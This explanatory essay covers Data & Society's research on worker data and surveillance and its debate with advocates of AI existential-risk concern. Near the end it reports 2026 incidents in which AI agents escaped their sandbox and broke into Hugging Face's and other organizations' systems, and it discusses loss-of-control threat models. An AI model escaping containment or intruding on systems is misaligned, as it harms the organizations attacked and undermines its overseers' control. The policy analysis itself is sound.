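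The institute's later work is more about who controls the data that work produces. For *Fashion's Data Doubles* (2025), Mateescu, West and Pinto interviewed 21 fashion models with help from the Model Alliance, an advocacy group. A brand can photograph or scan a model once, then use AI to make new images without hiring the model again. Many models never see their contracts with brands, because agencies sign for them. One model with a powerful agency and a trusted agent got more work through a digital double, but most interviewees with doubles did not benefit. In a separate poll of over 100 models and influencers, reported in the Model Alliance's *Current Research*, about one in five said someone had asked them to undergo a body scan.

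Longiaru, Negrón and colleagues (2025) argue in *The "Privacy" Trap* that privacy law is not enough, because an employer can protect workers' data and still use it against them. One technique they have in mind is synthetic data, artificial records that imitate real ones. Mateescu, Nguyen and Pinto (2026), in *Last Place in the AI-First Economy*, report that Amazon simulates warehouse operations with such data and uses the simulations to design performance benchmarks. Workers who miss these benchmarks face the same pressure as they would if the benchmarks were based on real records.

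CDEI's *Privacy Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) explains that federated learning trains a model by sharing updates to the model while the data stay where they are. A delivery company could use this method to find the smallest bonus that will keep a tired courier working. Each courier's phone would train a copy of the model on that courier's history and send back only the changes to the model, which the company would combine. The company would never collect the histories, but its model could still set each courier's bonus as low as possible. A law that only restricts the collection of personal data might not apply.

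The argument is sound, but Data & Society overstated it in its 2025 annual report, which presents the brief as showing that such techniques do "anything but" protect privacy. The techniques can protect privacy quite well and still leave workers with less control. Yew, Qin and Venkatasubramanian similarly argue that these techniques can support surveillance, but their work is not fully independent, since Venkatasubramanian sits on the institute's board.

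The newest kind of worker data in demand is first-person video of physical tasks, used to train robots to lift, squeeze and pour. The internet has too little of it. *Robotics Is Coming for Workers' Data* (McCullough, Newman and Nguyen, 2026) describes garment and construction workers in India recording their tasks, and DoorDash paying couriers to film theirs. Pay often falls as more people sign up. The paper also cites an Anthropic estimate that robots are a cost-effective substitute for people in only 0.3% of job tasks. Companies are already collecting the footage, though large-scale replacement by robots is still a forecast. Workers have reason to bargain early, because they cannot easily take the footage back if the forecast comes true.

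### How far interviews and forum posts go

Rosenblat and Stark warned that drivers who post in forums may be more opinionated than others, or may have gone there because something went wrong. Even so, a few drivers' accounts and some screenshots are enough to establish that Uber hid destinations, because it did so by design. They are not enough to establish what share of drivers felt cheated or what the average driver earned after expenses.

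Data & Society's *Beyond Disruption* drew on interviews with over 100 domestic and ride-hailing workers, according to Alex Rosenblat's author page on APO, an online library. *It's Always a Losing Game*, a 2025 paper by Sum, Shi and Fox at Carnegie Mellon University, used Reddit posts and interviews to study surveillance across several kinds of work. Workers in different industries made similar complaints, so Uber was probably not a special case, but people who post about surveillance on Reddit are not a random sample of workers.

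The best challenge to the Uber study comes from economists. In a survey that Uber commissioned, 85% of drivers called flexibility a major reason for driving. Survey answers may not match behavior, so for *The Value of Flexible Work* (2019), Keith Chen, Judith Chevalier and colleagues used Uber's records to estimate the lowest pay each driver would accept at different hours. They calculated that drivers gained more than twice as much from the arrangement as they would have from less flexible work. This is strong evidence that the freedom Uber advertised was real. It does not contradict Rosenblat and Stark's main finding, because a driver can value choosing when to work and still object to accepting rides without first seeing the destination.

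Measurements of AI's effect on jobs are less settled. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, used American payroll records and found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by more than a tenth relative to less exposed work. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, used Danish records and found almost no effect on earnings or hours. AI has improved a great deal since both studies, so neither is a good guide to the next few years. The institute deserves some credit because in 2024 Nguyen and Mateescu pointed to losses of entry-level jobs in animation and law. But they also wrote that the mass disruption people forecast had "failed to materialize", which was true but doesn't make future disruption unlikely.

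### From findings to policy

The research suggests some remedies. If drivers lose money because they cannot see where a ride is going, Uber could show them the likely pay and distance but withhold the exact address to limit discrimination. If home-care apps keep disabled people indoors, states can stop flagging visits outside the home. New York's Fashion Workers Act, in force since June 2025, requires clear written consent before anyone creates or uses a model's digital replica. This addresses the problem the models described, although consent protects them less if they fear losing work by refusing.

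The study shows that Uber exercised control over its drivers, which matters under employment law, but it doesn't settle whether they should be employees. That also depends on how much flexibility is worth giving up for a minimum wage or sick pay, which the study cannot determine. Rosenblat and Stark noted that a minority of drivers may do most of the driving. Full-time drivers probably have more to gain from employment than people who drive a few hours a week.

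The institute's broadest proposals also depend on values. In *Challenging Worker Datafication*, Mateescu (2023) set out options including union bargaining, data rights and bans on some data collection. Longiaru and colleagues go further and want workers to make decisions about technology. Seema Patel, a co-author of the brief, argues in UC Law San Francisco's *Do 'Privacy-Preserving' Technologies Harm Workers?* (2025) that rules aimed at each new technique will always lag behind, so policy should strengthen unions and other worker organizations. Someone could accept every finding about hidden fares and home-care apps and still prefer narrower rules, because they worry about the cost to consumers or think managers should run workplaces.

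Bargaining can work for workers who have a union. An arbitrator ruled that the news company Politico had broken the AI terms of its union contract because its AI tools fell short of journalistic standards. But Mateescu, Nguyen and Pinto cite a Brookings Institution report that found a "stark mismatch" between the occupations most exposed to generative AI and those where workers have union support. Relying on unions would therefore leave out many of the people most affected, unless the law first made it easier for them to organize.

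## Position on existential risk from AI

Data & Society argues that lawmakers should start with the harms that AI systems already cause, such as discrimination, wrongful arrest or intrusive monitoring at work, because it prefers to base policy on harms that researchers can document. It does not deny that AI could cause a catastrophe, but it disagrees about priorities with people who worry most about existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future.

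In May 2023, more than 100 AI professors, along with executives of AI companies, signed a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Jenna Burrell, then Data & Society's director of research, responded in June with *Artificial Intelligence and the Ever-Receding Horizon of the Future*. Burrell (2023) argued that a forecast of disaster creates urgency but can't be disproved, because the disaster hasn't happened. Burrell also noted that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had signed the statement soon after suggesting that the company might leave Europe because of European rules on present concerns such as privacy and policing. Suspicion of the executives' motives is reasonable, but most of the signatories were academics who did not work for industry.

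### Haven's case to the Senate

Janet Haven presented a fuller version of the argument to a US Senate forum on "doomsday scenarios" on December 6, 2023. *Written Statement of Janet Haven* (Haven 2023) contains three separate arguments.

The first concerned evidence. Haven said that hypothetical threats were by definition "unprovable and unfalsifiable", and saw no empirical evidence that justified focusing mainly on a superintelligence that humans could not control, or on a machine that finds and attacks weak points in critical infrastructure. Haven contrasted this with the fear of nuclear war, since people knew what nuclear weapons did. Haven told the senators that a possible doomsday "is, to be sure, a risk" that they should take into account, but objected to giving it their main or undivided attention.

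Haven combined two complaints here, that the threat can't be tested and that there is no evidence for it. If no observation could count for or against a threat, a lack of evidence doesn't count against it. People can also test for some extreme dangers. Haven's own statement describes researchers who tested whether generative AI could help create poisons and bioweapons, and who learned from this how a model might become an existential threat. The better complaint is that the evidence was thin in 2023, a claim that later events can overturn. The nuclear comparison is also awkward, since the clearest evidence of that danger came from the destruction of two cities, and lawmakers who waited for similar evidence about AI would act very late.

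Haven also equated artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that matches people across most mental tasks, with a "sentient superintelligence". The danger that most researchers who worry about AI describe requires only that a very capable system pursue a goal its makers did not intend, whether or not it can feel anything.

Haven also argued that the same laws can protect people from present and future dangers. Congress could require testing before release, impact assessments, human oversight and disclosure of the data behind a model. If developers had to disclose their data, for instance, officials could find material that would help someone make a chemical weapon, then have that material removed. Haven particularly emphasized the option not to use AI at all, which would let a government refuse systems that threaten everybody as well as those that arbitrarily deny people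 housing.

Two researchers who helped to collect signatures for the extinction statement had reached a similar conclusion four months earlier. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, traced both kinds of harm to shared causes. Developers do not know how to build AI that reliably behaves as they intend, and competition pushes organizations to use it without enough checks. The Dutch tax authority, for example, adopted automated risk profiles for efficiency, wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud and pushed them into poverty. Brauner and Chan proposed four remedies:

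- public oversight of the computing power and data used to build AI
- independent audits of AI companies, backed by safety standards
- human oversight of critical decisions, and no use of AI in the most dangerous roles, such as autonomous weapons
- more money for safety and for research on AI's social effects, and less for making models smarter

Haven could have accepted most of this list, but Brauner and Chan differed in the details. They wanted governments to monitor large uses of computing power, and auditors to look for systems that could copy themselves or subvert human control. An impact assessment like the one Data & Society ran in San José can bring out residents' fears about surveillance, but testing whether a model can break through a company's security takes specialists with access to the model. Congress could pass every rule needed for hiring software, and there could still be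 nobody qualified to test for the more extreme dangers. Haven's argument is a good reason to write laws that cover both present harms and extreme dangers, but a weaker reason to deal with present harms first.

The third argument was about alignment, the effort to make AI behave as its developers intend. Haven pointed out that alignment doesn't ensure those intentions are good. An AI system can be perfectly aligned with a malign government, or with a company that puts profit ahead of democracy, and better engineering will not fix that. Haven wanted Congress to give the public a say in what AI is for.

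This argument is the strongest, because it would remain true however capable AI became. But the technical work is still just as necessary. Brauner and Chan cite a health system intended to give care to the patients who needed it most. It used past spending to measure need, and so discriminated against Black patients, on whom hospitals had historically spent less. The system failed even though its purpose was acceptable. Public participation would be of little use if nobody could make the software do what the public had chosen.

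### The trouble with "AI safety"

Three weeks before Haven's appearance, Brian Chen, the institute's policy director, had gone further, arguing in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"* that advocates should be wary of a new, broad definition of AI safety (Chen, 2023). Kamala Harris, then US vice president, had just defined the term to include threats to individuals and communities as well as to humanity. Many advocates had welcomed her definition because it brought present harms into a discussion dominated by extinction.

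Chen relies on a historical comparison by the political scientist Naomi Murakawa. The Truman administration wanted to protect Black Americans from white mobs and described this as a right to safety from "lawless violence". This implied that lawful violence was legitimate. Reformers were left arguing about whether the police and prisons followed proper procedures, while governments built a larger, more modern system of punishment. Chen feared that AI policy could go the same way, and that activists would spend their time on standards, audits and reports and lose the chance to challenge the business of collecting data and weakening workers' bargaining power.

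The comparison is only suggestive, since one policy's history cannot prove where another will lead. But New York City's hiring law fits the warning well, because an employer can publish a bad audit result and keep using the tool.

Chen's warning is awkward for Data & Society, which has spent years developing audits and impact assessments. In February 2024 it asked the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that sets technical standards, for guidance on both, and on red-teaming. Data & Society's *Response to Request for Information (RFI) Related to NIST's Assignments* (2024) partly supports Chen's view. It treats the main obstacles to good audits as economic, and the central question as "who gets to audit whom and under what circumstances?" It also warns that benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models, are weak evidence of whether a model suits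 the job.

Even an independent auditor with full access who does excellent work could leave a company free to profit from data about its workers. Chen raises this problem, and better audits don't solve it. Haven's option not to use AI would solve it if agencies and workers had real power to refuse, but the institute's toolkit for city governments does little to help agencies do so.

In March 2024 Data & Society and 20 other organizations, including the American Civil Liberties Union, Mozilla, Consumer Reports and the Communications Workers of America, wrote to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo about the new US AI Safety Institute inside NIST. The letter, Center for Democracy & Technology's *Civil Society Letter to Secretary Raimondo* (2024), accepts that new risks deserve "some attention" but calls the evidence for existential risk largely speculative. It asks NIST to apply "AI safety" to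 the whole range of harms, including those from ordinary software that makes decisions about people. Data & Society's own summary is blunter and presents the letter as a response to the focus on speculative risks in industry and government.

The letter contains the most practical case for putting present harms first. NIST was facing budget cuts, and an agency with few staff cannot study everything. With the letter, the institute also set aside Chen's advice. Chen had urged advocates to resist the broad "safety" label, but four months later was one of two contacts for a letter meant to broaden it further. This was probably sensible, because the AI Safety Institute already existed and its priorities were still open to influence.

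NIST (2024) had also announced that February that it had set up a consortium to advise on the work, with members from industry, universities, government and civil society. The letter's signatories wrote that some of them were taking part but did not describe what any of them contributed.

### The argument since 2025

Some of the harsher criticism of existential risk comes from people near the institute who do not speak for it. In June 2025 Tech Policy Press ran a series in collaboration with Data & Society that included *The Myth of AGI*, by Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington. Hanna and Bender (2025) called AGI a vague term that helps executives avoid accountability, noting that OpenAI's charter defines it by economically valuable work, while a leaked agreement with Microsoft defined it as a system able to generate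 $100 billion in profit. They are right that the definitions are loose and convenient, but a system can be dangerous whether or not people agree on what to call it. They also described chatbots as programs that are good at predicting words, and treated the hope that AI might do science on its own as part of the myth. AI has advanced so much since then that this part of the essay is out of date.

The institute's founder, danah boyd, co-wrote an April 2026 paper with Janet Vertesi of Princeton, Alex Taylor of the University of Edinburgh and Benjamin Shestakofsky of Cornell. They published it under their university affiliations and did not present it as the institute's work.

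In *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI*, Vertesi, boyd and colleagues (2026) describe five "decoys", including safety, that draw critics' attention away from the growing power of AI companies and their investors. They argue that AI companies invoke extinction to present themselves as best placed to prevent it, and then race ahead with development. The paper similarly criticizes work much like the institute's own. Inviting communities to help design an AI system can make the system seem inevitable, and checking one algorithm for fairness can leave the company's power unchanged. The suggested remedies include stronger antitrust enforcement and higher taxes on capital gains.

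This is much closer to Chen than to Haven, and it identifies something that audits miss. But it is hard to say what would count as evidence against it. On this view, executives are protecting their power whether they oppose regulation or ask for it, and critics can help the industry without meaning to. Burrell's complaint that nobody can prove forecasts of extinction wrong applies here too.

The argument intensified again in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at the AI company Anthropic, warned that AI could end humanity. According to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026), Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had long expected a gradual and manageable transition, now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. Data & Society's staff do not seem to have responded publicly, though a brief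 comment to a reporter would be easy to miss.

Two other signatories of the 2024 letter did respond to the renewed debate. Evan Greer, director of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, distrusted the executives but thought people should believe them about the danger. The group's *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026) calls for strict rules to address past harm and prevent more. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, separated real safety concerns from "unsubstantiated extinction claims", according to the institute's *Press Archives*. Haven's 2023 statement has something in common with both positions.

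### Whether warnings distract people

Much of the institute's case rests on the claim that talk of extinction draws attention away from people whom AI is already hurting. After the September warnings, Natasha Lennard repeated the claim in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (2026), naming data centers and military AI among the things the public would overlook.

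One common version of the claim is that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms by increasing hype and investment. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) divides this into three steps: investment would have to rise, the talk would have to cause the rise, and the extra money would have to draw attention away from present harms. The second step is doubtful because the release of ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the worry about extinction.

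Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the effect on the public directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, all American except for 1,500 Britons in the second. Participants were randomly assigned to one of four groups. Three groups read five news headlines with short introductions, one about AI's existential risks, one about its immediate harms and one about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated what AI could do and how likely and serious various outcomes would be.

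The table shows how the existential-risk headlines affected those ratings. Asterisks mark results that remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests.

| Rating | February (3,000 people) | May (3,000) | June (4,800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks, 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms, 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
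| Likelihood of immediate harms, 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms, 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people more worried about catastrophe without making them consistently less worried about anything else. In every group, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones. Only the drop of 0.42 in May favors the distraction claim, but it narrowly missed significance after the correction and did not recur in June's larger sample. These results are good evidence that reading about extinction does not make ordinary people stop caring about bias or job losses.

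The survey experiments are much weaker evidence about lawmakers. A respondent can rate two dangers highly without choosing between them, whereas a Senate committee that spends a morning on one cannot spend that morning on the other. The experiments also tested five headlines, not years of coverage. The letter to Raimondo was about institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the findings leave open what happens to these.

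The evidence from institutions is mixed on whether concern about extinction draws attention away from present harms. Angela Müller and Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a European nonprofit that does comparable work, report that one foundation, Open Philanthropy, directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, they also note that a fellowship funded by the foundation placed a staff member with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later helped lead the forums at which Haven spoke. The placement shows that the foundation had access, but the forums' organizers also invited Haven. President Biden's 2023 order on AI covered housing, work and education as well as the most advanced models. Work on present harms has wealthy backers too, including the $500 million initiative that funds the institute's AI Civics program. None of this establishes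 whether present harms would have received more attention if nobody had mentioned extinction.

Haven also argued that Americans want present harms dealt with. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that in five national polls from 2026, between 55% and 77% of adults thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down. These results show support for more control over AI, but people can want a slowdown for many reasons. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) notes that Americans were turning against AI over jobs, electricity bills and data centers long before extinction became a mainstream topic.

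### The evidence in 2026

Müller and Spielkamp object to a popular way of deciding how much weight a possible catastrophe deserves, which is to multiply a small probability by an enormous number of future people. Suppose that a trillion people might live in the future, and that a project lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million. By this calculation, the project saves a million lives, which outweighs almost any present injustice. They argue that such probabilities are personal judgments presented as measurements, and that the calculation cannot account for rights and dignity.

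Those are fair criticisms of the method, but the case for worry doesn't depend on it. About eight billion people are alive today, so a 1% chance that AI kills them all means 80 million expected deaths. Anyone who wants to put present harms first therefore has to argue that the probability is very low, or that nothing useful can be done about it yet. Both claims depend on evidence, the subject of Haven's first argument, and that evidence has changed.

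In 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from their sandbox and hacked the website of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Fortune, 2026). A sandbox is a closed environment meant to keep software away from outside systems. Hendrix reports that agents operated by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all intruded on other organizations' systems within several months.

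These incidents make part of what Haven told the Senate out of date. Machines have now got around their makers' controls and broken into other people's computers, so such scenarios no longer belong to what Haven called "the realm of thought experiments". Haven also doubted that they were tractable engineering problems, but keeping an agent inside a sandbox is plainly an engineering problem, even if companies have not yet solved it.

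Other parts of the statement still hold. Breaking into a website is much less serious than attacking a power grid, let alone causing extinction. The incidents show that companies can lose control of an agent, but not whether they could lose it permanently. Haven opposed giving existential risk undivided attention, and the incidents don't justify doing so, because biased software still harms the applicants it rejects. Haven's call for mandatory testing and reporting looks stronger than it did in 2023, as does the option not to use a system. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for slower development, which the Trump administration has rejected.

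The incidents also make it harder to separate present dangers from future ones. When an AI agent broke into a company's systems, the company suffered a present harm. The cause was the loss of control that Haven treated as hypothetical, so an approach that starts from present harms now has to include this one.

That would require the institute to extend its methods. It has mostly studied what happens when employers, cities or state agencies deploy a system, and many of the rules it favors apply at or just before deployment. Those rules come too late if an agent escapes while its developers are still testing it. Red-teaming is a place to begin because it suits well-defined failures such as an escape from a sandbox. In its 2024 comment to NIST, the institute wanted red-teaming paired with disclosure and access for outsiders, which would matter even more inside an AI company than in an employer's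 hiring department.
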